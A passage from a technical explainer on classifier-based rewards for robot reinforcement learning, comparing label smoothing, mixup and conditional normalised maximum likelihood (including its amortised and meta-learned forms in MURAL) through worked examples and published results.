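The first and last rows also show the lowest and highest values that each reward can take under the formula. The overconfident classifier's logits ranged from −23 to 13.8, and smoothing keeps them between −2.2 and 2.2. But positions 0 and 0.25 now get exactly the same reward, so the policy gains no reward by moving the object from one to the other.

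Label smoothing stops the weights in logistic regression from growing forever, because pushing an output past its target raises the loss. For a success with a target of 0.9, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.33, while an output of 0.999999 gives 1.38. If successes and failures count equally in total, the model outputs about 0.09, 0.24, 0.48, 0.74 and 0.90 at the five positions, which is nearly the slope that mixup produced.

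This is a property of logistic regression, though, which can only fit a single S-shaped curve to the data. A deep network could output 0.1 up to position 0.3, jump to 0.9 there, and fit the smoothed labels perfectly. Positions 0.5 and 0.75 would then be false successes. They would score 0.9, the same as a real success, so the policy would have no reason to go on to position 1. If the network jumped at 0.95 instead, the policy would get no guidance until it had almost reached position 1.

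Mixup and smoothing work well together in theory. Blending smoothed labels gives the same result as smoothing blended ones, so the ideal output for the simplified track with mixup becomes 0.1 + 0.8x, which is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Mixup provides the slope, and smoothing keeps log p and the logit finite at both ends, which mixup alone would not.

### Which rewards does smoothing change?

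When the reward is p itself, smoothing with ε = 0.2 multiplies the ideal reward by 0.8 and adds 0.1. If every episode has the same length, this does not change which policy is best. Any benefit must then come from how the network behaves in states with little or no data, or from steadier training.

Adding a constant to the reward does matter when episodes end on success. Without smoothing, a state of certain failure earns nothing under p or −log(1 − p). With smoothing, it earns 0.1 per step under p and 0.11 under −log(1 − p). Nine steps of certain failure then match the 0.9 for finishing under p, and 22 steps earn slightly more than the 2.30 for finishing under −log(1 − p). Smoothing thus worsens the incentive to hover that these rewards already create. With log p, the reward at every step is still negative, so there is still an incentive to finish early.

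Smoothing also interferes with rewards that depend on a threshold. In *LAMP* (2026), a system for training robot hands, the robot gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends when the classifier's output exceeds 0.90. A classifier that perfectly fit smoothed labels of 0.9 and 0.1 would never exceed that threshold. It would reach *PAKT*'s threshold of 0.85 only in states where about 94% of the original labels were successes. Anyone adding smoothing to these systems would also need to lower the threshold, from 0.90 to 0.82 in *LAMP* and from 0.85 to 0.78 in *PAKT*.

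### Smoothing only the successes

Salimans and colleagues were working on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, whose image-producing generator and judging discriminator correspond to VICE's policy and classifier. They considered replacing the labels 1 and 0 by α for real images and β for generated ones. The ideal discriminator is then

D(x) = (αp_data(x) + βp_model(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)),

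where p_data and p_model are the densities of real and generated images. In a region full of generated images and almost empty of real ones, D is close to the constant β. Salimans and colleagues object that bad images there have no incentive to move nearer to the real data. They therefore set β to 0 and soften only the positives, a method known as one-sided label smoothing.

A GAN's generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, traced back through the pixels of the image, so it learns nothing where that output is flat. A reinforcement learning policy instead learns by comparing the rewards that follow different actions. A flat reward doesn't favour one failure over another, but the robot can still learn if it reaches a better state by chance, because reinforcement learning then credits the actions that led there.

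The form of the reward determines how much the flatness matters. The table shows how much the reward rises from a state with q = 0.0001 to one with q = 0.01, both of which look like failures.

| Reward | Targets 1 and 0 | Targets 0.9 and 0 | Targets 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| log p | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0.08 |
| Logit | 4.62 | 4.61 | 0.09 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

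Salimans and colleagues' argument carries over well to log p and the logit. These rewards are attractive mainly because they preserve differences among failures, and softening the negatives removes nearly all of those differences. The other two rewards barely distinguished failures even without softening. The table assumes, however, that q is small but measurable. In many robot tasks, the success examples include nothing like an early failure, so q is exactly 0 for early failures and any differences among them come from how the network generalises.

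On the track, one-sided smoothing moves the boundary towards the success examples. The failures still have the label 0, so logistic regression can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights, while the target of 0.9 keeps the output at position 1 near 0.9. By the time the output at position 0.25 has fallen to one in a million, the output is 0.0002 at position 0.5 and 0.04 at position 0.75. This removes the false success at 0.75, but using p as the reward then gives the robot almost no guidance until the object arrives.

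Label reliability also differs between GANs and robot success classifiers. In a GAN, every image labelled as generated is generated. VICE's negatives include the policy's own successes, while the person's success examples are usually correct. If smoothing is meant to allow for wrong labels, there is more reason to smooth the negatives than the positives.

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, reports another objection, that one-sided smoothing biases the ideal discriminator. With targets of 0.9 and 0, the ideal output is 0.9q. A policy that perfectly matches the success examples would get 0.45 instead of 0.5, and a logit of −0.20 instead of 0. The researchers who raised this objection preferred instance noise, adding random noise to the real and generated images until no boundary separates the two groups completely. On the track, enough noise would put examples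 of both kinds into the gap between 0.25 and 1, whereas label smoothing adds no examples there.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, offers a more hopeful argument. It cites evidence that label smoothing makes networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network, so a smoothed discriminator should resist the generator better. Classifier exploitation looks similar, but a robot can't adjust individual pixels. It has to fool the classifier by reaching a real physical state, such as position 0.75 on the track, which may differ greatly from anything in the training data.

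The tutorial also points out that smoothing lowers the classifier's confidence but keeps the target for each training example on the correct side of 0.5, so it never favours the wrong class on those examples. Mixup lacks this guarantee. In the three-point test described earlier, strong mixing made a network misclassify the middle point.

### REBOOT: smoothing alongside three other regularisers

*REBOOT* trained a four-fingered hand with 16 joints, mounted on a robot arm, to turn objects in its palm. The robot had two cameras, and its reward came from a VICE classifier that output log p. For each task, a person supplied 400 success images by placing the object in the palm in the desired pose. After each placement, the fingers closed for one second and the hand then moved randomly for 1.5 seconds. Each placement gave 25 images, so the success examples covered some natural variation around the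 target pose.

The classifier used several regularisers at once:

- mixup with α = 1
- label smoothing of 0.2
- a gradient penalty with weight 10
- dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training, at rates of 0.5 and 0.1 in different layers.

The label smoothing value, 0.2, appears only in the table of settings, without a definition. Under the formula used here, it gives targets of 0.9 and 0.1. Some programmers instead subtract the full 0.2 from the positive label, which could give targets of 0.8 and 0.2, so 0.9 and 0.1 are an assumption.

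The gradient penalty adds this term to the classifier's loss:

10(‖∇ₓD(x)‖ − 1)².

‖∇ₓD(x)‖ measures how steeply the classifier's output D changes when the input x changes slightly. The penalty is zero when the steepness is 1 and grows as the steepness rises or falls from there, so it discourages flat regions as well as steep ones. If D is a probability, a steepness of 1 along the whole track gives the same straight line from 0 to 1 that mixup produces. With images, distance depends on thousands of pixel values, so a steepness of 1 has no simple meaning. Label smoothing limits how high and low the output should go, but the output can still jump from one extreme to the other between two nearly identical images.

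In *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) studied a relative of VICE that learns from demonstrations and reuses old experience. It performed well only when they forced the learned reward to be locally Lipschitz-continuous, which limits how steeply the reward can change between nearby inputs. If this holds for success classifiers too, the gradient penalty probably contributed more to REBOOT than the smoothing did. A larger study by Orsini and colleagues is a reason for caution, because they found that explicit regularisation made a difference only on harder tasks.

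REBOOT's experiments instead tested whether a robot learns faster when half of each training batch comes from earlier tasks. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 5 degrees of the target angle.

| Object | With reused data | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Three-pronged object | 80% after about 6 hours | About 80% after more than 10 hours, for a different target pose |
| T-shaped pipe | 60% after 6 hours | 60% after 13 hours |
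| Toy football | 30% after 5 hours | 20% after at least 16 hours |

The football result may be due more to the difficulty of picking up the ball than to any fault in the reward. Between attempts, a separate policy had to retrieve the dropped object, and it succeeded 37% of the time with the football, compared with 61% for the three-pronged object and 67% for the pipe.

The further tests varied which object the old data came from, how much of it the robot reused, and whether the robot reused data or a whole trained policy. They also included longer training in simulation. None varied the classifier's regularisation, so the results show that a VICE classifier with label smoothing can train a real hand, but not whether the smoothing is necessary.

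The researchers kept the rewards that each earlier task's own classifier had given, a choice that shows a limit of these regularisers. A new task's classifier would probably give negligible reward to nearly all the experience from other objects, so the robot would learn little from it. Label smoothing would not have solved this problem, because it would raise all the old failures to about 0.1 and leave no difference between them.

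### Label smoothing in AVAIL

REBOOT's classifier settings resemble those of AVAIL, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, described in *Dexterous Manipulation from Images* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2022). AVAIL splits a long task into stages, such as reaching for a hose connector, grasping it, turning it and inserting it. A person supplies 300 images of the completed state for each stage, and each stage has its own VICE classifier. These classifiers use label smoothing of 0.1, which would mean targets of 0.95 and 0.05 by the formula above, along with dropout of 0.5 and mixup with α = 10.

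Mixup is much stronger here than in REBOOT. At α = 10, most blends contain between 30% and 70% of each image, so a blend of a success and a failure usually has a label near 0.5, which smoothing barely changes. Smoothing mainly affects blends of two successes or two failures, whose labels would otherwise be exactly 1 or 0.

After about 36 hours of unattended practice, the hand hung a hook on a handle in about 95% of attempts and inserted the hose connector in about 80%. It also learned to pick up a kitchen brush, scrape a plate with it, turn it over and brush the plate, with at least 80% success at each stage after about 18 hours. In simulation, the robot did better when the person split the task into more stages. The real robot learned faster when it chose the next stage by a learned rule than when it followed a fixed order. Xu and colleagues did not vary the smoothing.

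The stages themselves may explain much of AVAIL's success. Images of a firm grasp give the robot a goal partway through the task, so no single classifier has to guide it from start to finish. These images also provide real labels for the middle of the task, where label smoothing adds none.

Not every system of this kind relies on smoothing. Luo and colleagues describe the classifier rewards in SERL without mentioning it.

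### A direct test with preferences

The most direct test of label smoothing in a learned reward comes from a different kind of problem. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, studied robots that learn from preferences. A teacher watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A network assigns a reward r̂ to each step, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

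P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. The network trains by minimising cross-entropy against the teacher's choices, and the policy trains on r̂.

Lee and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Such mistakes often hurt learning in their benchmark, so smoothing had the potential to help. They replaced each label y with 0.9y + 0.05, which gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05, and trained a simulated walking robot with 500 answers from the teacher. Across five runs, they found only marginal gains from smoothing. Smoothing of this strength corresponds to an error rate of 5%, half the teacher's actual rate, so a stronger setting might have worked better, but they did not report results for one.

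This is mildly discouraging for VICE, which also trains on some wrong labels. But the setting differs from a success classifier's in several ways. Both clips come from the robot's own behaviour, so they can be hard to tell apart, whereas a success classifier becomes overconfident because a clumsy policy's states are easy to tell from the success examples. The policy's reward is also r̂, not the probability P. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, smoothing trains the total rewards of two clips to differ by about 2.9, but it doesn't fix the reward of any single state. The network already kept each r̂ between −1 and 1, so smoothing had less to correct. Finally, the robot received joint measurements instead of images, and the test measured how well it learned to walk, not whether it exploited errors in the reward.

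### Softer targets in recent robot work

No published experiment appears to vary label smoothing alone in a robot's success classifier. Two papers from 2026 use or test softer targets in related models, and in both the softness depends on time.

In *DexWAC*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model that chooses a robot's actions, predicts their results and estimates the reward. They spread the reward for success over the last steps of the episode, so that the model has more rewarded steps to learn from. A step k steps before the end gets a share proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), where σ sets how far back the reward reaches. With σ = 2, a state two steps before success gets about 61% as much as the final state. Every step of a failed episode gets 0.

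On the track, this would give position 0.75 an intermediate target once a successful episode had passed through it. Ordinary label smoothing can't do that because it gives all failures the same target. But the robot needs successful episodes first, which DexWAC gets from demonstrations.

*ActProbe* (2026) is a detector that tries to predict early that a robot's attempt will fail. Its usual labels mark every step of a failed episode with 1. The alternative was a ramp that labels step t of an episode of length T as t/T, so that early steps count as weak evidence of failure. The two did about equally well. On familiar tasks, the ramp raised the chance that a failed episode outscored a successful one from 91.6% to 93.1% in one benchmark and from 98.6% to 99.9% in another, and lowered it from 98.0% to 97.9% in a third. A quarter of the way through the episode, the ramp did worse on two of the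 three benchmarks. *ActProbe* kept the hard labels because they were simpler. No policy trained against the detector's scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether softer labels would have made those scores harder to exploit.

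## How does conditional normalised maximum likelihood decide how uncertain to be?

Conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML) changes how the classifier makes each prediction, whereas mixup and label smoothing change the examples or labels it trains on. To score a state, CNML refits the classifier twice on the original training data plus that state, labelled first as a success and then as a failure. It then compares how easily the model fits each label. If both labels fit equally well, the score is 1/2.

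The idea comes from research on data compression. Fogel and Feder (2018) developed it for classifiers in *Universal Supervised Learning for Individual Data*. They called it predictive normalised maximum likelihood, and many later papers use that name for it.

### Two refits for every prediction

CNML scores a state s in three steps.

1. Add s to the training data with the label 1, refit the model by maximum likelihood, and read off the new probability of success at s. Call it a.
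2. Take that example out, add s with the label 0 instead, refit, and read off the new probability of failure at s. Call it b.
3. Divide by the total, so that the two probabilities sum to 1: p = a/(a + b).

Each refitted model scores the label it has just been trained on, so a and b are both biased upwards, and the last step corrects for this. If s lies among hundreds of known failures, a model can hardly fit s as a success without misclassifying its neighbours, so a stays small while b is close to 1. If s is unlike anything in the data, a model can fit either label without misclassifying other examples, so a and b are both close to 1 and p is close to 1/2.

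### What CNML minimises

CNML is the best possible answer to a particular worst-case problem, in which it competes with a rival who knows the true label of s. The rival must choose a model from the same class and doesn't know which example is the test, so it has to fit all the examples together, as CNML's refits do. Fogel and Feder kept the rival from knowing which example is the test because a rival who could concentrate on that example would be impossible to compete with.

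Regret measures how much worse a prediction does than this rival's, using the logarithmic loss that classifiers train on. If the prediction gives success the probability q, the regret is

log(a/q) if s is a success, and log(b/(1 − q)) if s is a failure.

Raising q lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal at q = a/(a + b), which is the probability CNML gives, and the regret is then log(a + b) whichever label is correct. Any other q gives one of the labels a lower probability, and so a higher regret if that label is correct.

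The quantity log(a + b) also measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the choice of label makes no difference to the refitted model. With two classes, its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches when the model can fit either label perfectly.

The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, which suits a robot whose states depend on a changing policy. But it covers only one prediction at a time, while the classifier scores states throughout training, and those scores affect where the robot goes next. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) describes methods related to CNML that can handle a sequence of inputs chosen adaptively. The guarantee is also about predicting labels, so low regret doesn't ensure that a policy will find the goal.

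### The result for separate states

Li and colleagues worked out what CNML gives when the model has a separate parameter for each state, so that learning about one state says nothing about any other. This is called the tabular setting. Suppose the policy has visited s N times and the success examples include s G times. Then

p = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

The proof uses only the fact that, with one free parameter, the maximum-likelihood probability of success is the share of successes in the data, G/(N + G), as it was for the ideal classifier.

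- With s added as a success, there are G + 1 successes among N + G + 1 examples, so a = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1).
- With s added as a failure, there are N + 1 failures among N + G + 1 examples, so b = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1).
- The sum a + b is (N + G + 2)/(N + G + 1), and dividing a by it gives the result.

For a state that never appears among the success examples, G is 0 and the formula becomes 1/(N + 2). On the track, it gives these scores:

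| Position | Visits N | Success examples G | a | b | CNML score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 0 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The overconfident classifier gave position 0.25 a score of one in a million after eight failures. CNML gives it one in ten, and that score falls to one in a million only after about a million visits.

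The formula is the same as Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, which gives the probability that an event will occur on the next trial after it has occurred in G of N + G trials. Laplace derived the rule by treating every success rate as equally likely beforehand and then updating on the data. CNML gives the same probability without using a prior.

The 1 that the formula adds to each count depends on the definition of regret. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, study rules that add a constant to the count of each outcome. If regret is an average over data from an unknown but fixed source, and the task is to predict the next outcome, the best constant is about 0.509. Using it would lower the score at position 0.25 from 0.1 to 0.056, raise the score at position 1 to 0.94, and leave the unvisited positions at 0.5. According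 to *Relations Between the Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood Distributions and the Latent Information* (2014), two other versions of CNML approach Bayesian prediction with Jeffreys prior as the data grow. With two outcomes, that prior means adding 1/2 to each count. For the robot, these differences matter less than the fact that the score falls gradually as failures accumulate under all of these rules.

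### A bonus for rarely visited states

A reward of 1/(N + 2) is a form of count-based exploration, which gives the policy a bonus that shrinks as it visits a state more often. These methods usually need a way to count or estimate visits, but CNML gets the bonus from the classifier. In the same formula, the success examples raise the score at the goal.

On the track, moving from position 0.25 to position 0.5 raises the reward from 0.1 to 0.5. After eight visits to position 0.5, its score has also fallen to 0.1, while position 0.75 still scores 0.5, so the policy is rewarded for moving on. The object can therefore reach the goal even though the classifier's scores do not indicate where the goal lies. The formula gives every unvisited position the same score of 0.5, so if the track had a side branch leading away from the goal, the policy would be rewarded equally for exploring it.

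Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, ran into this limitation when they used CNML to choose practice goals for simulated robots. They measured uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of success and failure. This uncertainty is 1 at a score of 0.5 and 0.2 at a score of 0.1 or 0.9. They point out that seeking uncertain states is an uninformed search that need not lead to the desired outcome, so they added a term for states that score above 0.5. They also found that numerical errors sometimes made familiar states near the start look uncertain, and corrected for this with an estimate of how many steps each state was from the start.

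The theorem also doesn't specify which visits to count. If N covered all the robot's experience, repeated success would eventually reduce the reward for success almost to zero. After 8,000 visits to position 1, the score there would be 9/8,010, or about 0.001. Li and colleagues avoid this by building the classifier's data set from equal numbers of success examples and visited states. When the policy is always at position 1, N equals G and the score is exactly 1/2, as it would be with an ideal VICE classifier.

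A drawback of balancing is that it leaves out visits, which raises the scores of states the policy has already visited. With eight success examples on the track, a balanced sample would contain only eight of the 106 visits, perhaps seven to position 0 and one to 0.25. Those positions would then score 0.11 and 0.33 instead of 0.01 and 0.1. A state the policy has visited only once or twice will often be missing from a sample, and in the tabular setting it then scores 0.5, as if it were new.

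### When the model generalises

Li and colleagues argue that CNML becomes more directed when the classifier generalises across states. States close to success often resemble the success examples, so a model that treats similar states similarly should classify them as successes more easily. On the track, this depends on which model the refits use. The table below gives CNML scores for the tabular model and for two versions of logistic regression, with an extra column for an object that overshoots the goal and stops at 1.2.

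| Model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parameter for each position | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression, no limit on the weight | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, weight at most 10 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Logistic regression does generalise, since it fits a single curve to the whole track. Without a limit on its weight, however, it gives the same 0.5 as the tabular model at both unvisited positions. The boundary can go anywhere between 0.25 and 1 and be as sharp as necessary, so either position can be grouped with the successes or the failures. Both refits therefore fit their assigned labels completely, and normalising the two equal probabilities gives 0.5.

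Limiting the weight to 10 stops the curve from bending so sharply. Labelling position 0.5 a success now also raises the output at 0.25, where there are eight failures. That refit reaches only a = 0.36, while the refit with a failure label reaches b = 0.87, so the score is 0.30. At 0.75, a = 0.79 and b = 0.50, so the score is 0.61. The reward now rises all the way to the goal.

Most of that slope comes from the limit on the weight. An ordinary classifier with the same limit would already output 0.17 at position 0.5 and 0.71 at 0.75, and CNML moves both values towards 1/2. So a reward that guides the robot needs both a model that generalises in a useful direction and CNML to keep that model from being overconfident.

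The policy has never overshot to 1.2, but logistic regression gives that position a 0.97 probability of success, higher than the goal itself. The logistic curve must either rise or fall along the whole track, so a failure beyond all the successes is very hard to fit. An unfamiliar state gets 1/2 only if the model can easily fit either label there, and a rigid model may not be able to.

### A network that can fit anything

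Deep networks usually have the opposite problem. A network that can fit any label at any point gives a = b = 1 for every new input, so CNML outputs 1/2 everywhere except at exact repeats of the training data. The counts in the tabular formula rely on exact repeats, but two camera images are almost never identical. A flexible enough network could fit a success label to a near copy of a failure, even after training on thousands of similar failures.

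*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) calls this the infinity problem, because the total in step 3 can become infinite when labels are continuous. With a fixed set of labels, the total becomes a constant, which is just as uninformative. *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020) shows a milder version with logistic regression on points in a plane, where CNML gives the labels nearly equal probabilities across most of the area away from the data. Penalising large weights made the predictions less cautious.

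Fogel and Feder describe the choice as a spectrum. Each refit can maximise

log p(new label) + λ log p(training labels),

where λ sets how much the training data count. At λ = 1 this is CNML. As λ grows, the new example matters less and the result approaches the ordinary classifier. At λ = 0 the refit ignores the training data altogether, and the answer is useless.

How long each refit runs has a similar effect. With no extra training, the two probabilities are the original classifier's p and 1 − p. They already sum to 1, so CNML returns the original answer. With unlimited training, CNML with a flexible network returns 1/2. In between, the answer depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers may change. Fogel and Feder allow for this by defining a version of their method that can use any training procedure in place of maximum likelihood.

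In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) study learning when the model class doesn't contain the true source of the data. They treat CNML's setting, where the data can be arbitrary, as the extreme case. For the broader problem, they find that the regret depends mainly on the class of models the learner competes with, and much less on the range of sources that might have produced the data. A robot's designer therefore still has to face the choice of model class, even when the data come from a better-behaved source.

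### Refitting image networks

In *Deep pNML*, Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019) tested whether the refits are still informative for deep networks. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then added each test image to the training set with one of the ten labels and trained only the last part of the network for ten more epochs, repeating this for every label.

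Accuracy hardly changed, at 91.8%, but the average loss fell from 0.194 to 0.167 and its standard deviation from 0.822 to 0.314. The method mainly avoided very large losses on images that the original network had confidently misclassified. The regret also helped to identify those errors. On the roughly 70% of test images with the lowest regret, 99% of the predictions were correct.

The benefit depended on how much of the network the refits could change:

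| Layers the refits could change | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 92.0% | 0.203 |
| Last two | 92.1% | 0.173 |
| All seven | 91.3% | 0.244 |

Refitting every layer was worse than not refitting at all, as one would expect if the full network could fit wrong labels too easily.

In another experiment, Bibas and colleagues replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones. They report regret in base-10 logarithms, so its maximum with ten classes is 1. Regret averaged 0.49 with correct labels and 0.89 with entirely random labels, apparently because the refitted network could then fit almost any label. They conclude that regret remains informative when there is something to learn, and the figures support this. But they restricted which layers were refitted and for how long, so the experiment doesn't show that unrestricted CNML would work.

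A follow-up by Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaces the refits with a formula for the network's last layer. If the original network gives a label the probability p, the refit raises it to

p/(p + pʰ(1 − p)),

where h runs from 0 for an input much like the training data to 1 for a very unusual one. The method did better than its leading rivals on nearly all of 74 tests of detecting unfamiliar images.

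The formula also shows how an overconfident network can undermine CNML. With h = 0.5, normalising raises an original success probability of 0.01 to 0.085, but raises one of 0.000001 to only about 0.001. Bibas, Feder and Hassner note that the regret is 0 when the original network is completely certain, even far from all the training data. This is the same problem as the overshoot at 1.2, and it matters for success classifiers because their outputs are often extreme.

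### Amortised CNML

Full refits are also very slow. Zhou and Levine's amortised CNML, or ACNML, avoids going back to the training data. It first summarises that data as a bell-shaped distribution over the network's weights, centred on the trained values and narrow for weights that the data pin down tightly. To score a new input, it looks for the weights that maximise

log p(label) + log q(weights),

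where q is the density of that distribution. The second term penalises weights that would fit the training data badly. Five or ten gradient steps per label were often enough, and the probabilities are then normalised as before.

Zhou and Levine tested the method on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blurring. As the distortion increased, all the methods became less accurate, but ACNML's confidence fell further than the others' did. On the most distorted images, its expected calibration error was therefore much lower than that of a single network or of several methods that average over many networks.

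The results were less clear on familiar images. ACNML was underconfident on unrotated digits. On undistorted photographs, its calibration error with one network was 1.2% or 3.6%, depending on how it summarised the training data, compared with 4.3% for that network alone. With a larger network, its error was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for the larger network alone.

It isn't certain that ACNML did well because it approximates CNML closely. On the digits, Zhou and Levine also ran a version that retrained on the full data for five epochs per label. ACNML was more cautious than this version on almost every input, and better calibrated under the larger rotations. The approximation apparently constrained the weights less than the full data would have, and the extra caution helped on images where the network was often wrong. It might help a robot less, because too much caution makes promising states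 harder to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones.

A deep network can fit the same data in several ways that give different predictions for the new input, so the CNML probability isn't always well defined. Zhou and Levine suggest using the fit that gives the proposed label the highest probability. With a rough version of this rule, the full refits made less confident predictions and were better calibrated on heavily rotated digits.

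Ng and colleagues criticise ACNML for being slow, and for being unreliable when the original network is overconfident. Their method first softens the network's probabilities, because a penalty for moving away from very confident predictions can prevent a refit from fitting an unlikely label. It then estimates the effect of each refit without carrying it out. It matched or beat ACNML across tests of calibration, wrong labels and unfamiliar images, and ran 7 to 15 times faster.

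On a standard image network, ACNML took 0.37 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.0013 seconds for an ordinary prediction and 102 seconds for each epoch of full refitting. Its running time grows with the number of labels, so a success classifier with two labels would take about a fifth as long per state, or about 75 seconds for 1,000 states. A robot's policy may need rewards for many thousands of states as it trains, so Li and colleagues used meta-learning instead.

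## How does meta-learning make these probabilities fast enough for reinforcement learning?

CNML refits the classifier twice for every state it scores. Li and colleagues found that this took 15 to 21 seconds per state, depending on the task. Their robots collect 1,000 new states in each training epoch (one round of acting and learning), so scoring each new state once would take more than four hours. At that rate, training a single policy would take over a month, according to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), an article by the MURAL researchers.

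Almost all of that work is repetition, because the refits share all their data except one example. Meta-NML trains a network in advance to be a good starting point for all the refits, so that one gradient step (a single adjustment of the weights to lower the loss) can replace a full refit.

### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Meta-NML uses a version called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which is designed for any model that learns by gradient descent. One round of MAML for a network with weights θ goes as follows.

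1. Sample a batch of tasks, each with its own loss Lᵢ.
2. For each task, take a trial gradient step from θ, giving the adapted weights θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where α is the step size.
3. Measure each task's loss at its adapted weights, Lᵢ(θᵢ′).
4. Change θ to lower the sum of these losses, and discard the adapted weights.

MAML minimises the task losses after one gradient step from θ, whereas ordinary training on all the tasks would minimise them at θ itself. The starting weights can therefore fit every task badly, as long as one step on a task makes them fit it well.

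Finn and colleagues illustrate this with sine waves. Each task is to learn a wave of unknown height and phase from a few points. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way is given contradictory answers for the same input, and it adapted poorly to five points from a new wave. The MAML network adapted quickly. Even when all the points came from one half of the range, it predicted the other half because it had learned what the waves have in common. It also kept improving with further gradient steps, although it was trained only to do well after one.

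### Two tasks for every state

In meta-NML, each CNML refit is a task. Given a data set D of success examples labelled 1 and visited states labelled 0, a state xᵢ defines two tasks, which are to fit D plus xᵢ labelled as a success and to fit D plus xᵢ labelled as a failure. Like the sine waves, these tasks have different targets for the same input, so no single set of weights can fit both.

From n states come 2n tasks. Meta-training looks for the θ that minimises the average of

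L(D ∪ (xᵢ, y′), θ′), where θ′ = θ − α∇L(D ∪ (xᵢ, y′), θ),

over the states and both labels y′. (Li and colleagues print this as a maximisation, which must be a slip if L is a loss. Cho and colleagues, who reused the method to choose practice goals, write it as a minimisation.) The same data appear in the trial step and in the loss that follows it. Finn and colleagues use fresh examples for the second part, because they want the adapted network to generalise. A CNML refit only has to fit its data.

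Scoring a state s then takes two gradient steps, both starting from θ. One step uses D plus s labelled 1 and gives the probability of success, a. The other uses D plus s labelled 0 and gives the probability of failure, b. The score is a/(a + b), as before.

It might seem simpler to skip meta-training and take the two steps from an ordinary classifier. The track shows why this doesn't work. Suppose the data set has n examples and z is the logit at s. In logistic regression, the two adapted logits end up exactly

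α‖∇z‖²/(n + 1)

apart, where ∇z measures how z responds to changes in the weights. At position 0.5, ‖∇z‖² is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, and there are 114 examples. Even with a large step size of 1, the gap is only 0.011. The overconfident classifier's output of 0.01 becomes 0.0101 after the success step and stays at 0.0100 after the failure step, so the score is still 0.01, whereas exact CNML gives 0.5. For the network to fit either label with a probability of 0.88, the gap would have to be 4, about 370 times larger.

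In a deep network, the same formula holds approximately for small steps, and ∇z depends on the weights. Meta-training can therefore find weights where a small change alters the output a lot. Finn and colleagues similarly describe MAML as maximising how sensitive the losses of new tasks are to the weights. On the robot tasks, too, leaving out meta-training made the results much worse.

### The MURAL training loop

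MURAL puts meta-NML inside the VICE loop. The numbers below are Li and colleagues' settings.

1. A person supplies 150 success examples.
2. The robot runs its current policy for an epoch of 1,000 steps and stores the visited states as negatives.
3. The program samples visited states and builds two tasks from each, for a total of 128 tasks.
4. It builds the data set D from 2,048 examples, half of them successes and half visited states.
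5. It meta-trains the classifier on these tasks, starting from the previous epoch's weights.
6. It scores states with two gradient steps each, and the success probability becomes the reward.
7. The policy trains on these rewards with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that reuses old experience, and the loop returns to step 2.

Step 5 is short because the data change little between epochs. It takes one iteration of meta-training per epoch, according to Robohub's article. The program could meta-train less often, but it meta-trained every epoch in all the experiments.

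Step 4 draws 1,024 successes from a set of only 150, so each one appears about seven times on average. In the tabular formula, this repetition raises G at the goal.

### Keeping the queried state in every batch

Networks usually train on small batches of data instead of the whole set. This is a problem for CNML because the state being scored is a single example among thousands. With 2,048 examples in batches of 32, it would appear in only about one batch in 64. The training steps on the other batches would not use the proposed label and might undo its effect.

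Li and colleagues therefore put the queried state in every batch and reduce its weight to compensate. If a batch holds b examples, one place goes to the queried state and b − 1 are left for the data. A pass through N examples then takes

M = ⌈N/(b − 1)⌉

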